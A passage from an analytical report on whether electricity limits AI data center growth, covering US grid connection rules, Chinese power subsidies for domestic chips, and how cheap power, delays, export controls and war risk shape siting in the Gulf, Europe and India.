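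Epoch AI concludes that securing power is a major challenge but is unlikely to slow the growth of AI much. Developers can use the grid's spare capacity outside peak hours, start with on-site generation and split training across sites. They can afford these options because electricity is a small part of their costs.

SemiAnalysis, however, calculates that the American grid's spare capacity is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027. This is compatible with the Duke estimate, because SemiAnalysis measures spare capacity in the hours of highest demand, while the Duke researchers assume that new customers would cut back in those hours. If data centers require full power all year, the SemiAnalysis figure is the better guide to how many the grid can supply.

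Companies have delayed or canceled half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026, according to *Thinking fast, building slow*, a report from the insurer Allianz. The report also says that critical grid equipment now takes several years to arrive and that projected demand would require about 8,000 km of new high-voltage lines a year, around ten times the current pace. Power is probably not the only cause of the delays, since developers also face local opposition and chip shortages.

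So far the shortage seems to have delayed many projects without stopping the growth of the largest ones. The size of the largest project has kept doubling every ten months. Frontier companies can pay more than other customers for turbines, transformers and sites with existing connections, so a shortage may hold back ordinary data centers and factories before it holds back frontier training.

### The federal response

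In October 2025 the Energy Department directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, to begin work on national rules for connecting customers of 20 MW or more. The department suggested standard deposits, joint studies of new customers and new power plants, and making each customer pay the full cost of the network upgrades it needs. State regulators objected because they have traditionally controlled how utilities serve their customers.

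FERC chose a more cautious approach. On June 18, 2026, it ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to defend their existing rules for large customers or propose better ones. Latitude Media reported that the commissioners voted unanimously and declined to claim federal control over the connections. The orders did not directly change any rules, according to Foley's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

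FERC wants studies for customers of 50 MW or more to take 60 to 90 days. It also wants grid operators to offer temporary service while utilities build upgrades. Customers would have to commit to a minimum payment in case a planned data center never opens. Majkut and colleagues compared the six operators' existing rules with FERC's five areas of reform and found that the rules plausibly met FERC's expectations in only 6 of 30 cases.

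The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which serves the Great Plains, was furthest ahead. It already offered 90-day studies to large customers that bring their own generation. In June FERC also let it offer interruptible service for up to seven years while a utility builds the upgrades a site needs, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026).

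PJM had less success with an earlier plan to cut power to large customers that hadn't arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October, objecting that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

All six operators answered the June orders with new proposals between November 13 and 19. PJM would study power plants and large customers together and finish in one year instead of two. Customers could get power sooner by agreeing to reduce their use within five minutes of a request, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors. A customer that failed to do so would lose the service for 120 days the first time and permanently the second. A 1 GW site with no other source of power would waste $2.6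 billion in fixed costs over those 120 days, so owners would have good reason to install batteries or generators.

Four operators would also interrupt these customers automatically when the electricity price reaches a set threshold, from $25 per MWh in SPP to $250 in New England. Those thresholds are low for AI. The modeled site costs about $1,200 per MWh it uses, and most of that cost is fixed, so its owner would much rather pay $250 for electricity than stop computing.

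Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues on behalf of large companies that buy power that PJM's plan would create a single "mega queue" and slow down both new power plants and new customers. PJM has asked FERC for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027, so the first one-year studies would finish in 2028 at the earliest. Faster studies also won't shorten the wait for transformers and power lines.

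The six operators serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand, but two of the best-known frontier training sites are outside their territory. Abilene is on the Texas grid, which the orders don't cover, and Memphis gets its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility.

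## Can cheap power make up for less efficient chips in China?

Cheap power can offset much of the cost of the extra electricity that Chinese AI chips use, but it can't make up for the shortage of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Running all the AI chips Huawei makes this year would take less than 2 GW of power.

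### The reported discounts

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting the electricity bills of some of China's largest data centers by up to half. Only data centers that use Chinese chips qualify, a condition that may conflict with trade law. Beijing had banned certain Nvidia chips two months earlier, according to Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025). Several technology companies then complained to regulators that the Chinese replacements cost more to run.

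The newspaper's report of power subsidies relies on unnamed sources. Reuters' *China Offers Tech Giants Cheap Power to Boost Domestic AI Chips* (2025) attributes the account to the newspaper and its "people familiar with the matter". Wccftech quotes the original passage on foreign chips, which also credits "the people". Harici's *China offers deep energy subsidies to boost domestic AI chip industry* gives a more detailed account of the report but cites no tariff or official notice.

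The reported prices don't fit well with a 50 percent discount. According to Harici, industrial power in the three provinces already cost about 30 percent less than on the coast, and the subsidies would bring it down to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 cents) per kWh. If that were half price, the full price would be 0.8 yuan. But Chen gives the going rate in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, as 0.32 to 0.35 yuan, and Alibaba Cloud's Wang Chaoyang put the price in expensive places at nearly 0.7 yuan. Thirty percent less than 0.7 yuan is 0.49 yuan, and cutting that to 0.4 yuan is a discount of only 18 percent. Half is probably the maximum discount, which only a few sites get, and the typical discount may be much smaller.

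In a published 2024 policy, the Inner Mongolia government promises data centers low power prices and encourages multi-year contracts with wind and solar farms. AI computing centers that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed a set computing capacity can also be allocated renewable power projects. The policy's section on power supply sets no conditions on where the chips come from.

Hohhot, the regional capital, budgets 128 million yuan ($19 million) a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for vouchers that help companies pay for computing time, as 廉 (2026) reports. China Mobile's AI computing center in Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, according to a city press release cited in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. Halving that bill alone would cost about 145 million yuan, more than the city's entire computing and AI budget.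 If the discounts are as large as reported, most of the money must come from elsewhere, such as provincial budgets, grid companies or power plants that sell at a loss.

### How much more electricity Chinese chips use

Suppose an operator in Inner Mongolia can choose between Nvidia chips at the full power price and Chinese chips at a discount. For the same work, the power bill for the Chinese chips relative to the Nvidia chips is:

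relative power bill = energy ratio × (1 − discount)

The energy ratio is the electricity the Chinese chips need divided by what the Nvidia chips need for the same work. If electricity for the Chinese chips is half price, they are cheaper to power when this ratio is below two. Whether it is depends on the kind of work and which Nvidia chip they are compared with.

| What is compared | Nvidia baseline | Energy ratio | Power bill at half price |
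|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | H20 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 25% to 35% lower |
| Speed of reading memory | GB200 NVL72 | 1.9 | 5% lower |
| Calculations | GB200 NVL72 | 2.5 | 25% higher |

The token figures come from experts cited by Harici. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, from the generation before Blackwell. Tom's Hardware notes in *Chinese provinces offer steep power discounts to AI companies using China-made chips* that the gap with Blackwell would be larger.

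The other two ratios come from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a SemiAnalysis analysis by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025). It compares Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the Blackwell rack in Epoch AI's cost model, with a Huawei system that links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, and the system draws 4.1 times as much power as the Nvidia rack.

The ratio of 2.5 is fairly consistent with published figures. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the Huawei system's speed as about 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion calculations per second) and the Nvidia rack's as about 180. The Huawei system is therefore 1.67 times as fast but uses 4.1 times as much power, which gives a ratio of 2.46. The same article puts the ratio at 2.3, and the subtitle of the SemiAnalysis piece puts it at 2.6. Over that range,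 Chinese chips running on half-price electricity would cost 15 to 30 percent more to power than Blackwell chips running on full-price electricity, for the same amount of computing.

For inference, the memory ratio can matter more than the calculation ratio. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token it generates, and it often spends more time reading than calculating. A 50% discount on electricity would roughly cancel Huawei's disadvantage in memory, but it would leave a gap in training, which involves more calculation.

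Few Chinese operators have the choice in this example, because Beijing has banned some Nvidia chips and Washington restricts sales of the best ones. New data centers with any state funding can't use foreign AI chips, according to Semafor. For those operators, the discount mostly compensates for a decision the government has already made. The discount could still influence companies that can get Nvidia chips, which Chinese AI developers continue to prefer, according to Epoch AI.

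### The same work at an American site

An American competitor would use Blackwell chips or newer ones, so 2.5 is the better ratio for comparing the two countries. The table shows the cost of the electricity needed to do the work that a Blackwell system does with 1 kWh. The American price comes from Epoch AI's cost model.

| Site | Price per kWh | Electricity needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Blackwell | 8.34 cents | 1 kWh | 8.3 cents |
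| China, reported price after the discount | 5.6 cents | 2.5 kWh | 14.0 cents |
| Ulanqab at 0.35 yuan | 5.2 cents | 2.5 kWh | 13.0 cents |
| Ulanqab at half that price | 2.6 cents | 2.5 kWh | 6.5 cents |

The Chinese site breaks even at 3.3 cents per kWh, close to the 3 cents Zheng reported for Chinese data centers but well below the ordinary price in Ulanqab.

Even at 14 cents, the extra power adds less than 6 cents to computing that costs about $1.20 in Epoch AI's model. Buildings and cooling are a bigger problem, at about 20 cents for every kWh the site uses in the same model. A site that needs 2.5 kWh for the same work also needs about 2.5 times as much cooling and electrical equipment, which would add 29 cents at American construction prices. Construction is probably cheaper in China, but a discount on electricity doesn't reduce this cost.

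The price of the chips matters most. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on the 950DT, but about the same memory bandwidth. For work limited by computing performance, the extra cost of Chinese chips is therefore far more than a company could save on electricity.

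The gap in efficiency may also widen. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell. A system as efficient as Huawei's 910C would then need 13.5 times as much electricity as Rubin for the same computation, and it would match the American power bill only if electricity cost 0.6 cents per kWh. This is a worst case, because the 5.4 is Nvidia's own figure and Huawei's newer chips should be more efficient than the 910C.

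### Moving computing to the wind and sun

China's policy of moving data centers west is older than the American chip controls. The government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing nationwide in early 2022, with eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters. Washington first restricted sales of advanced AI chips that October. The program was originally meant to use western land and renewable power and relieve the eastern grids.

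The rules have since become stricter. China's 2024 action plan for greener data centers gave the hubs priority for new large sites and set a target for them to host more than 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025. New data centers at the hubs must get at least 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources, up from 50 percent in 2021, according to China Policy. They can meet this requirement by buying green certificates, so a site may still run on coal power at night.

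In 2026 planners began to treat computing as part of the power system. Damien Ma's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) compares the five-year energy plan released in June with the previous one. The old plan listed data centers as infrastructure to build, while the new one treats computing as demand to be connected directly to clean power plants. Ma thinks Beijing wants data centers to use up surplus wind and solar power, noting that the biggest clusters are in the regions with the highest curtailment. That pattern alone doesn't prove the motive, because those regions also have cheap power and plenty of land.

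A separate plan from May 2026 calls for data centers to use more electricity when it is plentiful and less when it is scarce. One data center in Ulanqab, run by Zhongjin Data, already runs AI training around midday, when solar output peaks, and data backups at night, when the wind is strong. China Policy reports that the site can shift more than 30 percent of its capacity this way.

Most operators have little reason to shift their power use to cheaper hours, because leaving chips idle loses them far more money than the electricity costs. They can avoid that loss by rearranging jobs to keep the chips busy, but this takes effort and adds risk. China Policy reports that Yue Hao, an engineer at a subsidiary of State Grid, argues that most trials of flexible demand are still experiments because the payments rarely cover the risk.

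Surplus wind and solar power alone can't supply a data center. Zhongjin Data's site is designed to use 2.1 TWh a year, an average of 240 MW. Its own 300 MW of wind and solar power, with storage, covers only about 40 percent of its needs. The rest comes from green power bought on the market and from the public grid.

### What companies are building in Ulanqab

Ulanqab, about 350 kilometers northwest of Beijing, is the best-known test of the policy. Its data centers used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. That is an average of about 920 MW, slightly more than Epoch AI's modeled gigawatt site would draw. The city had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025.

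Wang told Chen that the low power price was the main reason Alibaba Cloud built in Ulanqab, where it now runs nearly half of the data centers. But the company also wants to be close to its users, and a signal takes only 4 milliseconds to travel from Ulanqab to Beijing and back. Other western regions have cheap power too, so the short distance to Beijing probably explains part of the city's success.

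Announced capacity far exceeds actual use. The energy company Envision opened its Galaxy Campus in August 2026 with a planned capacity of 2 GW, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). That is twice what all of Ulanqab's data centers drew on average in the first half of the year. Envision hasn't named its chips or revealed how much of the campus is running, according to The Next Web.

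Satellite images give a better idea of progress at the 221 MW site run by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI estimates that the site's first four buildings were operating by December 2025 and that it will reach 700 MW in late 2027. ByteDance may own and use the chips there, though Epoch AI calls this speculative. The first building opened about 15 months after workers began clearing the land, and the next group is taking around two years. Building in the city evidently typically takes longer than the 100 days in which Alibaba Cloud says it can put up a modular data center.

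Epoch AI estimates that the VNET site has the computing capacity of 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A 130-kilowatt Blackwell rack provides about 1,400 per megawatt, 2.5 times as much. This agrees with the SemiAnalysis ratio but doesn't confirm it, because Epoch AI derived the site's capacity partly from assumptions about chip efficiency. A site in Hohhot that also uses some older Huawei chips provides about 480 per megawatt, based on Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

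Official numbers for Ulanqab are hard to reconcile with these estimates. The Next Web gives the city's running capacity as 172,000 petaflops, which would be about 174,000 H100-equivalents if officials count calculations at the same precision as Epoch AI. VNET alone would then have 70 percent of the city's computing, although Alibaba Cloud runs far more data centers there. Either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or the official count leaves out a lot of computing.

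DeepSeek is the most closely watched newcomer. In April 2026 it advertised jobs in Ulanqab managing data center construction, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). Most other details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who describe a site of roughly 1 GW that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

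The same sources say DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips for the site. Together they would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimates suggest the order equals half of the 950DTs Huawei will make in 2026. Other customers want the chips too, so filling the order could take more than a year, according to Outlook Business.

DeepSeek's project is the best-known plan to combine cheap western power with Chinese chips, but the company plans to use these chips for inference and currently has no plans to train models on them, according to TechNode (2026). It tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia, Epoch AI reports. The delivery company Meituan, however, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

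### Empty data centers and late substations

Cheap power has also led western provinces to build data centers that few customers use. Some run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, against a government goal of 60 percent, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an analysis from an Australian defense think tank. Local officials used subsidies and tax breaks to compete for investment, and some built without enough fiber lines or nearby customers. Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI and computing. In the 2024 action plan, the government told cities to stop planning new clusters if less than half of their rack space was occupied.

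Some western hubs have high occupancy. In Qingyang, Gansu, China Mobile has filled 85 percent of its 27,000 racks, according to the trade newspaper China Electronics News. The company's first AI building there houses a cluster of 10,000 Chinese chips for inference. Alibaba Cloud ran out of capacity in Ulanqab after demand jumped in late 2023. The occupancy figures count racks, though, and an occupied rack can hold chips that are idle most of the day.

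The Strategist takes the electricity discounts as further evidence of weak demand. Trivium China's *China subsidizes power for AI data centers* (2025) reads them as Beijing using one of its few advantages over the United States. Trivium's explanation fits the timing better, because the discounts followed the Nvidia ban and the companies' complaints. China can also have too many data center buildings and still be short of chips. Demand for good chips isn't weak, since ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba all rushed to order Huawei's newest chips in April 2026, according to The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* (2026).

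Grid planners risk building too much capacity or building it too late. Yue Hao says data centers in the northwest reach only 30 percent of their planned load by their fifth year. If a utility builds a substation for the full load, each kWh it sells at that point has to cover more than three times the planned share of the substation's cost. But Wang Zesen, a researcher at another State Grid institute, says a new computing center takes about eight months to build, while the substation it needs takes three to five years. If the utility waits until the customer's demand is certain, the finished data center may not have enough power for years.

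Forecasts of data centers' electricity use don't help much to answer this question because they differ widely. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, expects Chinese data centers to use 329 TWh in 2030, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), while the official projection is about 800 TWh. BloombergNEF also finds that more than half of planned data center capacity is now in the north and northwest. To limit duplication, Beijing requires large projects to get national approval before construction starts.

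Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American cloud companies outspent the four largest Chinese firms on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. The gap may be partly misleading, because Chinese companies also rent space in state-backed data centers and so don't have to build as much themselves. But a shortage of chips would also hold down spending.

### Is China short of power or of chips?

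China as a whole is limited more by chips than by power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. At the VNET site's ratio of 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt, Huawei's chips would need about 1.6 GW, or 1.8 GW with cooling. At its 2025 pace, China builds enough generating capacity to supply that in about a week, even allowing for the low average output of solar and wind. Nvidia's chips would need about 16 GW if they were all as efficient as Blackwell, which helps explain why American companies worry so much about power.

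Cheap electricity doesn't ease Huawei's main bottleneck, which is the supply of high-bandwidth memory. The company has relied on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Power would matter more if Chinese chip production grew rapidly. In an optimistic Epoch AI scenario, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. At today's efficiency, those chips would need 22 to 32 GW for computing equipment and use about 150 to 230 TWh a year. That is less than a tenth of what China's planned new power plants could generate, but it might be hard to connect so much demand to local grids so quickly.

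Bernstein's Qingyuan Lin, by contrast, expects a surplus of the less powerful Chinese inference chips by 2028, according to Reuters. If Lin is right, electricity costs could determine which of those chips stay in use, and the provincial discounts would matter more than they do now.

The DeepSeek project will be an early test of whether chips or power is the limit in Ulanqab. Chips are the limit if the site has power in late 2027 but its halls are half empty, and power is the limit if Huawei delivers the chips before there is a substation to run them. Comparing how much electricity each campus has contracted for with how much it uses would show which is the limit across the region.

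If the electricity discounts work, data centers with Chinese chips should grow faster in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia than in similar provinces without the discounts, and total computing in China should rise too. If the discounts only change where data centers are built, the provinces are paying to take projects from each other.

For frontier training, a leading Chinese model trained mostly on domestic chips in western China would be a real example to support Lin Boqiang's argument that cheap power can work around the chip controls. The developer would also need to disclose how many chips it used and how long the training took, because a run that succeeded only by tying up a large share of the country's best chips would still point to a chip shortage.

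## Can other countries attract frontier training with cheap power?

Other countries probably can't attract frontier training with cheap power alone. Based on figures from the Carnegie Endowment's model of ten countries, cutting the price of power by one cent per kWh for a data center's whole life is worth about as much as opening it one month sooner. No leading AI developer has said that it trained a frontier model in the Gulf, Europe or India because power was cheap there.

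### The same data center in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what a hypothetical 100 MW data center with Nvidia's GB200 chips would be worth to its owner in the United States, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Britain, Finland, France and Germany. For each country, they projected twelve years of revenue, subtracted costs and taxes, and added the site's estimated value at the end of that period. They discounted future money by about 6 percent a year, so a dollar received a year later counts as about 94 cents.

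The American site came out at roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that the owner loses when one thing changes.

| Change to the American site | Value lost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opens 3 months later | 178 |
| Opens 6 months later | 353 |
| Opens 1 year later | 543 |
| Opens 18 months later | 877 |
| Electricity costs 50% more | 221 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| No state tax breaks | 338 |
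| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

In the model, power at the American site costs 7.5 cents per kWh. Each extra cent adds about $59 million to the owner's costs over the life of the site, and a three-month delay adds the same amount per month.

Most of the modeled cost of a delay comes from receiving the money later. A one-year delay takes 5.5 percent off the site's value, and discounting every dollar by one more year would take off 5.7 percent. The estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's cost model, in which a one-year delay costs $140 million to $790 million per 100 MW, depending on whether the chips can run elsewhere.

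The time from project approval to first operation varies widely between countries. The last column below uses the American delay costs to estimate how far below the American price a country's electricity would have to be to offset its slower start.

| Country | Months to first operation | Price advantage needed (cents per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | none |
| United States | 24 | – |
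| United Kingdom | 34 | about 8 |
| South Korea | 40 | about 13 |
| Germany | 42 | about 15 |

Free electricity in Britain, South Korea or Germany would save a developer only the 7.5 cents that power costs at the American site, which is not enough to make up for the delay. Some developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because of the German connection backlog.

The United Arab Emirates ranks first overall, 3.5 percent ahead of the United States in second. Finland, Canada and India follow, and Germany is last. But a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, and being a year faster would move India from fifth to second.

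The building times are the weakest part of the comparison. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had 20 usable projects from Epoch AI's data. Projects with their own power took 13 months on average, and those on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months and averaged them. They made the increase partly because connection queues have grown and the sample probably favors fast projects. They had much less data for other countries. The estimate of 39 months for a grid connection in India is based mainly on two sites built by one company, Colt. The two-month gap between the Emirates and the United States could easily be an error, but the 18-month gap for Germany is less likely to be one. Two months would also account for only about $120 million of the Emirates' lead of roughly $350 million, so taxes and other costs must matter there too.

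The model has other limits as a guide to frontier training. Its 100 MW site is too small, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. They also assume that a site earns the same revenue in every country, though they found that cloud companies charge 23 percent more for computing in South Korea than in most of the others. In their model, a 5 percent rise in revenue increases a site's value by 8.5 percent, so a lasting 23 percent premium would move South Korea from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. But those prices are for inference, and a company training its own model gains nothing from them, so equal revenue is a better assumption for training than for serving users.

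Export controls are not among the model's inputs either, and for the country it ranks first they matter more than anything else.

### The Gulf needs American permission

The Emirates can offer land, gas power, state money and utilities that put AI projects first. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It is part of a planned 5 GW campus that would be the largest outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, leads the project. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and the partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

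In return for the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut their AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Such large concessions make it hard to credit cheap power with attracting the project.

Two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete by December 2026, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). That was fast, about 19 months after the announcement, but 200 MW is 4 percent of the planned campus, and the buildings can't be used for computing until their chips are running. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the first gigawatt will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models, which is a use for inference. OpenAI could also train models there, but 200 MW is small for training by current standards.

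American rules on who can receive AI chips changed twice in the second half of 2026. On July 10 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, dropped the license requirement for some buyers in the Emirates. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists these buyers as Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies and several American firms. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names the Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, and the American firms include Amazon, Apple and xAI. All other buyers in the country, including unlisted state-owned corporations, still need a license.

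G42 and Core42 will have to reapply to keep their exemption unless they "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. The Emirates set out to become an AI power of their own, but their leading AI company may have to become American to keep easy access to chips.

The second change, by contrast, tightened the controls. Since November 19, a data center that uses advanced American chips to provide significant computing to Chinese companies has needed a license, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that Chinese customers could otherwise get around the controls by renting chips in a third country. The rule also requires licenses for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand,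 because buyers there might pass them on. It took effect three days after the government made the text public.

American-owned data centers in those five countries are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian company with cheap power and a grid connection may therefore have to wait for chips that a nearby American company can import freely. If this continues, the best way for a host country to get frontier chips will be to attract American data center owners.

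Saudi Arabia is further behind. The July exemption doesn't cover it, so its companies still need licenses. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 GW of data centers and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At the $38 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model, 6 GW would cost about $230 billion, and $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW. Humain can also borrow and find partners.

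The Gulf's power supply also has limits. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus alone could use a quarter as much electricity as the Emirates use now. If the Saudi and Emirati projects both reached their full 11 GW and ran around the clock, they would use about 96 TWh a year, equal to 12 percent of what all the Gulf countries generated in 2023.

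### War can cost more than cheap power saves

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In an April video, the Iranian military named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location, near an air base that hosts American troops.

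Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the Emirates are rethinking the rest of the campus. The first phase would go ahead with more protection, but the remaining capacity would probably be spread around the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and they might put the most sensitive military data inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

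Splitting the campus across several sites would not necessarily rule out training, because the Emirates are small enough that distance would hardly slow a training run shared between sites. But each site would need its own power lines, substations and defenses. The country's main advantage is that it can build one enormous site quickly, and several protected sites would probably take longer.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated what the war could do to the value of their 100 MW site.

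| | Delay | Rise in construction costs | War insurance, yearly | Value compared with the US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | none | none | none | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% of investment | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% of investment | 7.8% lower |

Insurance alone could wipe out the savings from cheap power. For a gigawatt site that costs $38 billion, a premium of 1 percent is $380 million a year, or more than 5 cents per kWh. The average Emirati business saves less than 4 cents per kWh compared with the American price. The premium may also be higher than 1 percent, since one estimate after the fighting began put war cover in the Gulf at 5 percent. If that were a yearly rate and an owner could insure the whole site at it, which is doubtful, the premium would be $1.9 billion, about three times the modeled American electricity bill.

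An owner can also go without insurance, or a government can promise to pay for the damage. Neither would recover a lost training run or the months the company spent replacing its chips.

### France prepares sites and Britain discounts power

France has nuclear power to spare. In 2024 it exported a record 89 TWh more than it imported, enough for about twelve sites like the one in Epoch AI's model. It doesn't need American licenses for the chips. To shorten the wait for power, the government has chosen twelve sites where the land permits are already in place, plus four near power stations that it says can connect almost immediately.

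Investors have responded by announcing €109 billion of commitments to French AI, by the government's count, including the two gigawatt campuses planned by Fluidstack and the Franco-Emirati venture. Fluidstack rents out computing, so its tenants will decide whether its site trains models or serves users. Mistral, a French AI developer, has reasons to build at home that have little to do with the price of power.

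Little of this is running yet. Europe's publicly reported major AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

Public programs have been slower still. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. In June 2025 the EU had 76 expressions of interest, and OpenAI's site in Abilene was receiving its first chips. By December Abilene was running about 100,000 chips, while the European Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals. A year later, hosting a gigafactory might no longer be enough to attract a frontier training run, because the largest sites keep growing.

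Britain has a harder problem with price. The average British business pays 44.5 cents per kWh, about 37 cents more than the model's American site. Over the life of a 100 MW data center, that gap would cost the owner around $2.2 billion, as much as four years of delay. Large users pay less than the average, but even half the gap would be a serious handicap. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity along with faster planning approval and grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think governments are probably wasting money when they subsidize power for data centers, because any project that can get connected will be profitable anyway. Their argument is least convincing for Britain because its power is so expensive.

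A modest discount wouldn't change much, though. A three-cent discount would be worth about as much as opening three months earlier, while the government hopes the zones will speed up connections by up to five years. A grid connection takes about three years in Scotland, compared with five or more in much of the rest of the country, so a zone's location may matter more than the size of its discount.

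Britain is also home to Google DeepMind, a leading AI lab. But the lab can train models in its parent company's data centers around the world, so having researchers in London doesn't bring the chips to Britain.

### Sweden withdrew its tax break and India added one

Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centers almost to zero in 2017 and ended the relief in July 2023, which raised their power price by about 3.6 cents per kWh in most of the country. The same increase would add roughly $256 million a year, or 3 percent of the total cost, for Epoch AI's gigawatt site.

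Companies kept announcing projects in Sweden after the tax break ended. Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would spend 33.7 billion kronor ($3.2 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure there, and a year later the investment firm Brookfield announced an AI data center for up to 95 billion kronor ($10 billion). This is only weak evidence that the tax break was unnecessary, because demand for AI computing took off at about the time it ended, and Sweden might have attracted even more investment by keeping it.

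Cheap northern power has attracted ordinary data centers. In 2013, Facebook opened one in Luleå, in northern Sweden, to serve its European users from a place with plenty of hydropower and cold air. Finland does well in Carnegie's ranking for similar reasons, and because its authorities handle several permits at once.

India, moving in the opposite direction from Sweden, has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign data center operators that serve customers around the world. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that this could save the owner of an eligible 100 MW site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the owner would gain by opening a year earlier. Exempting imported equipment from duty also helps, though probably less, since they estimate that a 20 percent tariff on servers would cost an American site only $172 million.

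The tax holiday is an expensive way to make up for slow construction. At that rate, India would give up more than $5 billion in tax on one gigawatt of capacity, if the company would have come anyway. Transmission lines between Indian states typically take 30 to 36 months to build, and land disputes often add years. Colt opened a 100 MW data center in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

India has also attracted big announcements. Google said in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion over five years on an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. India has a very large number of AI users, and the tax holiday rewards companies for serving customers abroad, so most of these sites are more likely to be used for inference than for training.

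### Ireland ran out of room

Ireland became one of Europe's main locations for data centers despite having the European Union's highest business electricity prices. American technology companies came for low corporate taxes, fast fiber links and access to the European market, and they built data centers that mostly serve users.

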